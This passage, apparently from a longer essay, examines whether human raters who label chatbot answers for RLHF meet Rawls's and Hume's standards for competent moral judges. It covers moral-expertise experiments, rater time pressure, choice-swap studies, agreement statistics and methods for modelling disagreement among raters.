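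A medical licence is a better credential than agreement with a developer's researchers, because the developer didn't decide who would get one. It also fits Rawls's account, since medical training is known to help people find out whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril. But it covers only part of the judgment. A doctor knows how likely kidney damage is, but her licence doesn't make her a better judge of how much to alarm a nervous man about a small risk, or whether to comfort a daughter who moved her mother into a care home. Some doctors judge these things very well, but the licensing exam doesn't identify them.

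Employers don't seem to have a credential for moral judgment. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* lists specialist roles in several fields, but its sample job for safety evaluators, whose work includes flagging harmful answers, is titled "Generalists". Rawls might not object, since he didn't require competent judges to have more than normal intelligence. But the test then has to find out which generalists are reasonable and sympathetic, because a degree doesn't show that.

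### Are ethicists better judges?

If moral judgment is a skill that people learn through study, professional ethicists ought to have it. Experiments have shown that ordinary people's verdicts on imaginary cases depend on irrelevant factors such as the order of the questions. Some philosophers have defended their use of such cases by replying that trained philosophers would do better. According to Tobia et al., this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

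Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. For a second experiment, designed to give philosophers every chance to show expertise and reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

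Each participant read two cases much like Singer's trolley and footbridge. In one, someone could divert a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in another version, by pulling a lever that dropped a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others.

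Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions the same rating when the sidetrack case came first, and 56% when it came second. The order therefore seems to have affected whether roughly three in ten of them saw a moral difference between the cases. The shift among other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but that difference could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that specialists are worse.

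The wording of a question also affected participants' answers. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people and chose between a plan that would certainly save some of them and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised that neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects.

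The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because, if he were right, the wording should have had the same effect whether people saw a question first or second, but it had less effect when the question came second.

Horvath and Wiegmann's later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, was slightly more favorable to ethicists. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by drawing it toward a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five he would save or the one he would kill. The wording significantly changed laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. Across all five cases, however, the effect of framing didn't differ significantly between the two groups.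 In a discussion below the article, Horvath and Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of tests. They think philosophers may turn out to be better at resisting particular kinds of bias, but researchers would have to establish this separately for each kind.

These experiments all use imaginary cases, which Rawls excluded, and ethicists may do better with problems that they have had time to study. The results are a good reason not to treat a degree in ethics as proof that a rater's quick choices are sound. They don't show that philosophers are bad at ethics, since someone can construct excellent arguments about honesty and still react differently when the order of two cases is reversed. A developer can deal with order effects more cheaply by showing prompts to different raters in different orders, so that the effects tend to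 cancel out.

### Can a psychological test do better?

Tests of reasoning measure a real ability, but apparently not resistance to the effects of wording and order. Earlier research had found that philosophers do better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong, but wording and order affected philosophers as much as anyone. Tests of knowledge have a similar limit. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a validated test to identify people who knew the philosophical debate about free will well. Their level of extraversion still helped to predict whether they thought someone was morally responsible.

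Psychologists have also tried to measure moral judgment itself. In the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, people read dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs, and then say which considerations matter most. Their scores don't depend on whether they approve of the theft, which is consistent with half of Rawls's rule. But people score higher if they choose the considerations that Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development places at its most advanced stages. This comes close to measuring which principles a person accepts, and Rawls also said that competence can't depend on those.

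### A test based on Rawls's four characteristics

Rawls gives enough detail about intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy to suggest exercises for each. The table uses the care home dispute.

| Characteristic | What the applicant does | What the designers mark |
|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence | Answers ordinary reasoning questions | Whether she reaches an average standard, with no credit for exceeding it |
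| Knowledge | Reads the family's file and may look things up | Whether she noticed the gas and the sleepless nights |
| Reasonableness | Argues for both sides, then reads a new fact | Whether she sees how the fact bears on the case, even if her verdict stays the same |
| Sympathy | Describes what the move means to the mother and to the daughter | Whether people who have been in those positions recognise the description |

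The table doesn't require the applicant to side with the mother or the daughter. To keep the test neutral, the people who mark the arguments shouldn't know the applicant's verdict, and they should include some who think the daughter did wrong.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people judged answers with the help of arguments from language models. The researchers didn't want to select judges by their accuracy on the hardest questions, so they removed those who agreed least with the others and those who wrote poor explanations. The two measures ranked people similarly, which is encouraging for a test based on explanations, although the questions had right answers.

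The same researchers used a quadratic score to train people to state how confident they were. In a common version, a person loses the square of the gap between her confidence and the truth, so she loses 0.81 if she is 90% sure of a wrong answer and 0.36 if she is 60% sure of it. Factual questions scored this way would show whether an applicant fits her beliefs to the evidence, which is part of what Rawls means by reasonable.

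Rawls also wants judges to know their own leanings. To test this, an applicant could judge the care home case and, some weeks later, a similar one in which a son moves his father. An applicant who blames the daughter but excuses the son should be able to say why. This test isn't neutral, because its designers have to assume that the child's sex makes no moral difference, but neither is Rawls's requirement of equal care. Given the ethicists' results, the pass mark would have to allow for some inconsistency.

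The test would not show whether an applicant uses these abilities when nobody is marking her. Rawls requires a judge to have the desire as well as the capacity to consider every interest, but a clever person who wants the job can describe the mother's grief beautifully without caring about it. The test would also favour people who write easily over good judges who don't.

Without an answer key for moral questions, a developer couldn't easily check that a qualification test identifies competent moral judges. It could compare high scorers' choices with those of people it already trusted, but that would test whether the high scorers choose as those people do.

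## Time pressure and considered judgment

A competent judge can still give a poor verdict if she has to hurry. Several of Rawls's and Hume's conditions take time to meet. Rawls asks that the judge inquire carefully into the facts, feel certain of her verdict, and consider a real conflict of a kind she has had a chance to think about. Hume wants a critic to read an important work more than once.

### Minutes per task

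In 2023, Bloomberg obtained documents from contract workers who rated answers by Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. According to OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, which quotes Bloomberg's article, the documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no special expertise in them. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* adds that Google warned the workers in its instructions that Bard's answers often misrepresented the sources or added things the sources didn't contain.

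More recent figures come mostly from workers themselves. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group thought the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally.

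The survey probably overstates how common the problem is, since the organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which tend to attract people with complaints. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots.

In interviews, a worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, which gives workers a financial reason to stop deliberating when the paid time runs out. A former worker for Outlier described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

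Suppose a prompt and two answers total 900 words, and a rater reads 240 words a minute. Reading them once takes her three minutes and 45 seconds. In a five-minute task, that leaves 75 seconds to look anything up, compare the answers and decide. A second reading of the kind Hume recommends would take her well past the limit.

Raters face other obstacles to careful inquiry besides short deadlines. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, forbade its content moderators to ask each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate. After laying off hundreds of people, GlobalLogic also told one team of highly educated raters that their workload would increase. Allwork.Space, summarising a 2025 WIRED report, describes strict time limits for such raters. According to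 AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google stopped encouraging raters in late 2024 to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood.

These figures don't show whether raters have more or less time than they did in 2023, because the three-minute and five-minute tasks came from different contractors and involved different work. Some specialists have much more time. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer scientific questions that each took about two hours, though these people were writing answers rather than comparing them. Even professionals may have to work fast to earn decent money, according to a 2026 feature in The Verge that Longreads quotes.

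### Swapped choices

If raters made considered judgments, we would expect them to remember what they had decided a few seconds earlier. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by adapting a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People in the 2005 experiment noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

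Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each of them 20 comparisons from a public dataset of chatbot answers. The answers were at most 500 characters long. After ten of the comparisons, a new page asked the participant to justify their choice. Six of these pages showed the answer the participant had picked. The other four showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

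Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One of them had chosen a sensible answer that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that the preferences that enter training are unstable. The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, and a real rater pipeline records the original click. The result is more relevant to Rawls's requirement that judges feel certain, since someone who was sure that one answer was better would presumably be surprised to see the other recorded as her choice.

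However, some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 95%, who have a reason not to argue with a client. Participants also couldn't check by looking at the two answers side by side again.

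Moral choices may be firmer than choices between answers about Lucifer. When Hall and colleagues used a similar trick on people's own moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes. That is far more than 9%, but people still often defended the opposite of what they had first said. A rater comparing answers about somebody else's sister probably cares less about the choice than those people cared about their politics.

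Wu describes no time limit for participants, although people on such platforms usually earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Participants wrote about as much, and took about as long, when justifying swapped answers as when justifying their own. Asking raters to explain their choices therefore won't show a developer which choices they thought about.

### Choosing the same answer twice

The simplest way to find out whether a rater's choices are stable is to give her the same comparison again some weeks later. Developers more often measure whether different raters agree, which can't answer this question. Suppose again that 73% of choices favour honesty about the wedding dress. If every rater wavers, and picks honesty with probability 0.73 each time she sees the pair, she will repeat her own choice

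$$0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61,$$

or 61% of the time. If instead 73 raters in 100 are firmly for honesty and 27 are firmly against it, everyone repeats her choice every time. But in both cases two randomly chosen raters agree 61% of the time, so a developer who looked only at agreement couldn't tell a wavering group from a divided one.

Rawls would set aside the waverers' judgments because the waverers don't feel certain. He would also set aside the firm raters' judgments, which aren't stable because competent people haven't decided the case the same way. More time might help the waverers make up their minds, but it would probably make little difference to a rater who is already sure.

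The evidence Wu cites suggests that raters' judgments are partly stable and partly changeable. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in more than 30% of the examples they studied and traced them to systematic factors, not random noise. But other research has found that small changes in how a comparison is worded or displayed can shift raters' choices. Outsiders can't easily use existing data to determine how stable raters' judgments are because preference datasets, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, don't reliably identify which rater made which choice.

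A person tested twice on the same pair may remember her first answer and stick to it. In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people became more likely to choose faces they wrongly believed they had picked before. A developer would therefore need to leave a long gap between the tests and hide the repeated pair among many new ones.

Wavering also affects reward models in a way that developers might miss. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels in a small reward model's training data, the model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% of the labels at random halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, took reversing about 33%.

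When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because hurried raters are most likely to go wrong on close calls, and hard moral questions are often close calls. But haste should do less damage than Wu's reversals, because a rater who guesses on a close call picks the wrong answer about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label on the narrowest-gap pairs.

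### Strain that more labels can't remove

Guessing at least tends to cancel out over many comparisons, while the lasting strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among raters would not. It is still only a hypothesis, but their formula lets us work out how far strain could mislead a developer. The share of choices that favour an answer is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the share among rested raters, $f$ is the fraction of labels that come from strained raters, and $\delta$ is how much strain changes the share.

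Suppose 60% of the labels come from rested raters, who prefer answer A 70% of the time, and 40% come from strained raters, who prefer it 30% of the time. Strain then lowers the share by 0.4, and the data give

$$0.7 + 0.4 \times (-0.4) = 0.54.$$

With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000, it shrinks to about one point, and the developer can be very confident that the true figure is close to 54%. The extra labels make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the 70% that rested raters would have given.

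A low $\beta$ can widen the difference, as it does for other biases in the ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rested raters' 70% preference for answer A corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, and the mixture's 54% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.16. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta = 0.25$, a model trained on the rested raters gives answer A about 97% of the time, and a model trained on the mixture gives it about 66% of the time.

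Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar choices, so a large group may give less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in clusters of 200, and the correlation within a cluster is 0.1, then 1,000 raters are about as informative as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters, so the 0.1 is an assumption. The correlation would make the developer's estimate less precise but wouldn't move the average away from 54%.

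A developer could test the hypothesis with its own records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters' choices to drift during a session, and many raters' choices to shift together after a change in working conditions. The hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed steady after the developer allowed for changes of topic, model and instructions. If a contractor shortened its estimated times, the developer would have a useful natural experiment, since the same people would be rating similar prompts before and after.

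### Invented cases

Giving raters more time wouldn't satisfy Rawls's demand for real conflicts, because most of the cases they see are hypothetical to them. Somebody may have made up the sister and her dress to produce training data. Some prompts do come from real users, but the rater can't tell which, and the user won't receive the answer the rater picks.

An invented case can still involve a kind of problem that the rater knows, and that familiarity was the point of Rawls's demand. Most people have had to decide whether to tell someone an unwelcome truth, so a rater probably has experience relevant to the wedding dress case. Few have had to decide whether a novelist's questions about poison have gone too far, so a rater may be considering that problem for the first time, with five minutes to decide.

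A developer could also argue that the conflicts are real because the trained model will go on to answer thousands of real people with real sisters, so the rater is choosing a policy for real cases. This seems right about the effect of her choice. But it doesn't make her familiar with the conflict or ensure a fair hearing for the people in it, as Rawls wanted. Developers could come closer by using real requests, with the senders' consent, and giving them to raters who have faced something similar.

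### The case for quick intuitions

Perhaps raters' first reactions are good enough that they don't need much time. Rawls wanted intuitive judgments, though not hasty ones. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments arise from rapid, automatic evaluations and that conscious reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If he is right, more time might improve a rater's reasons without improving her verdict.

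Some evidence supports this. In Wu's experiment, some participants who didn't object to a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen. Apparently they had responded to something in that answer when they chose it, and this still influenced the reasons they gave. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of the cases influenced people who had to wait and consider both sides of a case as much as it influenced people who answered quickly.

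Quick choices can also be only moderately reliable and still be useful. Wu's participants matched the labels that earlier raters had given the same pairs only 56.1% of the time. Two raters who were each right about two-thirds of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would agree about that often. Condorcet's theorem shows that many such choices together can be quite accurate. (The figure would fit raters who were usually wrong equally well, and many of the pairs had nothing to do with morality.)

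People's quick judgments seem to go wrong in the same direction. In a well-known experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Developers can cancel a preference for one side of the screen, as they can cancel order effects, but they have to know about a bias before they can cancel it.

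Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite research finding that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, because rules of thumb trade accuracy for speed. They give the example of Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

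The Linda problem has a right answer, so we know that the intuition is wrong. For the wedding dress, we would need some other reason to trust or distrust a first reaction. Long practice with feedback would be one good reason to trust it. A nurse who can tell at a glance that a patient is getting worse has learned from what happened to earlier patients. Raters get plenty of practice, but they usually learn only whether they matched a gold label or another rater, not whether the sister was hurt.

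Horter and colleagues propose giving suspect choices less weight instead of slowing raters down. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a bias explains a rater's choice, and the developer multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by

$$w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $w$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of about 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets about 0.05. At that low weight, the formula predicts a nearly even split whatever the two scores are, so the choice teaches the reward model very little.

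This worked in their tests, which used questions that psychologists and others had designed to trigger biases. The researchers simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and models trained with the weights chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without them. But the simulated raters weren't hurried people, and the researchers had known answers to calibrate against. On a moral question, the language model itself would have to judge whether a preference for kindness over honesty was a bias.

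### What slower rating would cost

A developer who wanted verdicts closer to considered judgments could pay raters by the hour and give them time to look things up. A rater would read the case, read both answers twice, choose one, and record how sure she was. She could also say that she couldn't decide or that the verdict depended on a fact she didn't have. Some days later, she would judge the same pair again, with the answers in the opposite order and without seeing her earlier choice. The developer would treat her verdict as considered only if it was confident and the same both times.

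Wu suggests that raters should also commit to explicit criteria before choosing. This would make choices more consistent, but if the criteria were ethical, it would break Rawls's rule against systematically applying principles. Asking raters which facts matter to the choice would be safer. Some developers might also want raters to discuss the case, which raises separate questions about agreement.

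Suppose the first sitting takes 30 minutes and the second takes ten. The median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey was $15 an hour, and the scientists in The Information's report earned $100 an hour. The table uses those wages and 33,000 comparisons, about the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward model data.

| Kind of rating | Minutes | Wages per comparison | Wages for 33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
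| Quick, at $15 an hour | 5 | $1.25 | $41,250 |
| Slow, at $15 an hour | 40 | $10 | $330,000 |
| Slow, at $100 an hour | 40 | $67 | $2.2 million |

These figures cover only wages, and contractors charge developers considerably more than they pay workers. Frontier developers today probably also collect far more comparisons than OpenAI did in 2022. But a developer could slow down only the judgments on moral questions. Only about 1% of InstructGPT's prompts called for a moral judgment, which would be 330 of the 33,000. Five raters could each judge all 330 slowly for $16,500 at the lower wage or $110,000 at the higher one, a small sum for a company that spends billions on training data.

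The bigger problem is the verdicts the developer has to discard. If 60% of verdicts were confident and consistent, each usable one would cost about $17 at the lower wage, and the discarded 40% would mostly concern the hardest cases. Rawls could leave those cases out, but a chatbot still has to give the daughter some answer about the care home.

Repeating a comparison is also a weak check on any single verdict, because a rater who tosses a coin will match herself half the time. The check is more useful over 20 repeated pairs, where the coin-tosser will repeat about ten of her choices and a rater with a 90% chance of picking her preferred answer each time will repeat about 16.

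Before paying for any of this, a developer could assign the same comparisons at random to quick and slow raters. It could check whether the slow raters were right more often on questions with known answers, such as the one about ibuprofen, but on moral questions it could check only whether they were more consistent and less swayed by an answer's length or position. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest the gains would be modest, but their participants had to wait only 15 seconds before answering, and a rater who comes back days later has had much longer to change her mind.

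## Disagreement among raters and the expectation that good judges converge

Two raters can know the facts, take their time and stick to their choices weeks later, and still prefer opposite answers. Firth, Rawls and Hume would each treat this differently. On Firth's analysis, an act on which ideal observers disagreed would be neither right nor wrong. Rawls wouldn't count a judgment as considered if competent judges split on it. Hume thinks some differences are blameless, and one of his examples fits chatbot answers well. Some readers like conciseness and others like "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression", and he thinks a critic who approves of only one style is mistaken.

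All three still expected good judges to agree about a great deal. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls hopes that open discussion will gradually lead competent people to accept the same principles without pressure. Disagreement among raters doesn't refute him, because raters are often hurried or short of facts. Disagreement that continued after their conditions improved would be stronger evidence against him.

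### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can flatter them when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each check 100 chatbot answers, and each marks 80 as safe and 20 as harmful. They agree on 74. But if each had scattered her 80 "safe" marks at random, we would expect them to agree on about 68, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

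$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a value of 0.19 is poor. The raters agreed on 74 answers, which means they marked the same 67 answers safe and the same seven harmful. The second rater therefore flagged only seven of the 20 answers that the first rater flagged, compared with the four expected by chance.

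When raters compare two responses shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. The same 74% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.48. It is therefore misleading to compare agreement percentages for safety labels with those for pairwise comparisons without correcting for chance.

A low kappa is a bad sign only if the raters should all reach the same answer. Coyne thinks agreement statistics make sense when raters are imitating the designers or finding out a fact, but not when a developer wants to know what a community thinks, because the range of opinion is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

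### How often raters agree

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, in which the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Those researchers presumably understood the task as well as anyone could, yet they agreed no more often than the contractors did. At Anthropic, raters agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26. In 2026, Wu's participants agreed with earlier raters 56% of the time, a kappa of only about 0.12. These projects used different prompts and raters, so these figures aren't evidence that agreement has fallen since 2022.

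Two or three raters per item are too few to show how opinion divides. If the public were evenly split on whether an answer was safe, three people picked at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, is a rare exception. In one part of it, more than 100 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, small enough to tell an even split from a large majority.

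Making raters pick a winner can also exaggerate their differences. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote 107 prompts based on topics Malaysians discuss online. Three of the recruits judged each prompt's three responses, marking each one as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the most popular one would have discarded another that most raters accepted.

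The participants accepted 65% of the responses they read. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority approved, which is close to the 79% the study found. The study does show that people can often accept several answers, but the 79% doesn't show that they had settled views about which ones.

The method of counting also matters a great deal. Response A was the single winner on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, and anyone who saw only the winners would think people disliked C.

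Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied where disagreement comes from. Seven people compared pairs of responses in 21 cases on which language models had disagreed. Two raters chose the same winner 57.6% of the time on average, about what we would expect if most cases split the group 5–2 and some split it 6–1. But when the raters compared the responses on one quality at a time, they agreed 92.8% of the time, so they mostly saw the same qualities but weighted them differently.

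This study had only 55 comparisons of single qualities, and the researchers chose the cases. The pattern was less consistent in their much larger study of language models acting as judges. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons overall, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy, so not all disagreement comes from weighing the same facts differently.

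The wedding dress case probably does, though. Nearly every rater will see that response B is more honest and response A spares the sister's feelings, but they disagree about which matters more.

### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them wasn't paying attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes such mistakes from cases where several answers are good because users want different things. One user may find a detailed answer helpful while another finds it too long. Hume thought this sort of difference blameless.

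Ambiguous questions also cause disagreement. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking what year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Raters who choose different years may agree on all the historical facts. An answer that gives both dates would probably satisfy everyone.

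Another Malaysian dispute that Chua and colleagues mention has no such answer. In a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, 49% of young people supported keeping special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Both sides presumably understood the question, and they disagree about what is fair.

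Some raters may have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' choices range from stable preferences, through weak ones formed while answering, to clicks with no preference behind them. It recommends finding out where a choice falls in this range before deciding how to combine it with others.

Developers can remove some rating errors automatically. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that filters out logically inconsistent labels and keeps honest differences of degree. Raters differ in degree when, for example, both call the first answer good, but one calls the second answer normal and the other calls it bad. The method doesn't help with the Malaysian survey or the wedding dress, where people disagree about which option is better.

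### Five situations with one score

A reward model can't tell these causes apart. In each row of the table, ten raters compare the same two responses.

| Cause | What the ten raters do | Expected choices for A |
|---|---|---|
| Moral difference | Six firmly believe A is right, and four firmly believe B is | 6 |
| Taste | Six like long answers and pick A, and four like short ones and pick B | 6 |
| Ambiguous prompt | Six read the question one way and pick A, and four read it another way and pick B | 6 |
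| Uncertainty | Each picks A with a probability of 60% | 6 |
| Carelessness | Two read carefully and pick A, and eight click at random | 6 |

If this pair were the only data, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula would give the same score gap every time:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

This happens because the formula uses only the number of choices for each option, so it averages over people with different views just as it averages over rested and strained raters.

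But the five situations call for different remedies. The careful raters in the last row all preferred A, so the gap of 0.41 is much too small, and the developer needs better raters. A developer could rewrite an ambiguous prompt or train the model to ask what the user means. The developer could also let users choose the length of their answers. More time might help the uncertain raters.

A developer couldn't tell from the votes alone which situation it was in. It could also ask raters to judge the pair again, state how they understood the question, and describe the main difference between the responses, since a rater who couldn't describe it probably hadn't read them.

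### Keeping the range of opinion

Many developers lose information about disagreement even before fitting a model, because they combine several raters' choices into a majority label. A 6–4 vote then gets the same label as a unanimous one. The simplest remedy is to train on the share of votes for each option. Coyne thinks this share is the right thing to record if the developer wants to know what a community thinks.

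Even so, a Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote only by bringing the two scores closer together. It gives no sign that people feel strongly on both sides. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that predict two numbers for each response, an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, which is larger when people's opinions vary more. In the usual version of such a model,

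$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r'}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. An answer that everyone finds passable and one that half the raters love and half hate can have the same average and very different spreads. A developer that knew this could prefer the first for a general audience.

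However, comparisons alone don't determine the spread. A 60% vote for A fits an average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4. The method therefore adds a second kind of data, called anchors. It also needs datasets in which several people judged each pair, and the researchers tested it on four public ones with about 8,000 to 40,000 examples each.

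Another approach is to model each rater separately. Coyne describes jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system predicts how every rater in a dataset would judge a new item, and a developer then chooses which raters should decide the result and in what proportions. Because it keeps track of who made which choices, it can in principle distinguish two firm camps from ten people who are unsure. It can't do this with the many public datasets that don't identify raters.

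Gordon and colleagues found that a toxic-comment classifier scored worse once they properly counted the labels of people outside the majority, and concluded that no classifier could satisfy every user. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Davani and colleagues found that models that preserve individual raters' perspectives can do better than majority voting on subjective tasks. These results are compatible because a classifier's score depends on whose labels count as correct.

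These methods preserve disagreement but don't show its cause. Ratings could vary widely because conscientious people have different values or because raters clicked carelessly. A model of an individual rater will also copy her prejudices along with her insights.

### Does discussion produce agreement?

Discussion helps when a question has a correct answer. In the Cicero labelling system, discussion between raters raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a task about relations between people and places in a text, and from 66.7% to 98.8% on a task based on a word game. In the 2024 experiments with debating language models, people who heard both sides argue answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. One person may notice a clue that the others can then check, like the key in Hume's wine cask.

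Experiments on moral and political questions have had more mixed results. In a 2019 study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, 3,288 people at live events rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. The participants then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. A second study had 582 participants. Groups that reached agreement often included someone who was confident in a moderate view and others who weren't confident in their extreme views.

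This suggests that discussion works best on the uncertain raters in the table and worst on the two firm camps. Small groups might also reach different agreements, with one settling on a rating of 3 out of 10 and another on 7, depending on who is in them. And people may accept a compromise for the group's sake without changing their minds.

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in which a language model acted as mediator. It read a small group's opinions on a social or political issue, wrote a statement meant to express their common ground, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. This is encouraging, but a statement can win everyone's support by being vague about what divides them. Two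 people could both endorse "honesty matters, and so does kindness" and still give the brother opposite advice about the dress.

Cao and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that information alone would make raters agree. If raters already see that one response is more honest and the other more comforting, they won't learn which quality matters more by reading more closely. An argument might change how much weight they give each quality. But Hume thinks that although we can adopt an earlier age's opinions about theoretical questions fairly easily, it takes "a very violent effort" to change moral feelings we have grown used to. If he is right, a half-hour discussion won't change raters' judgments much.

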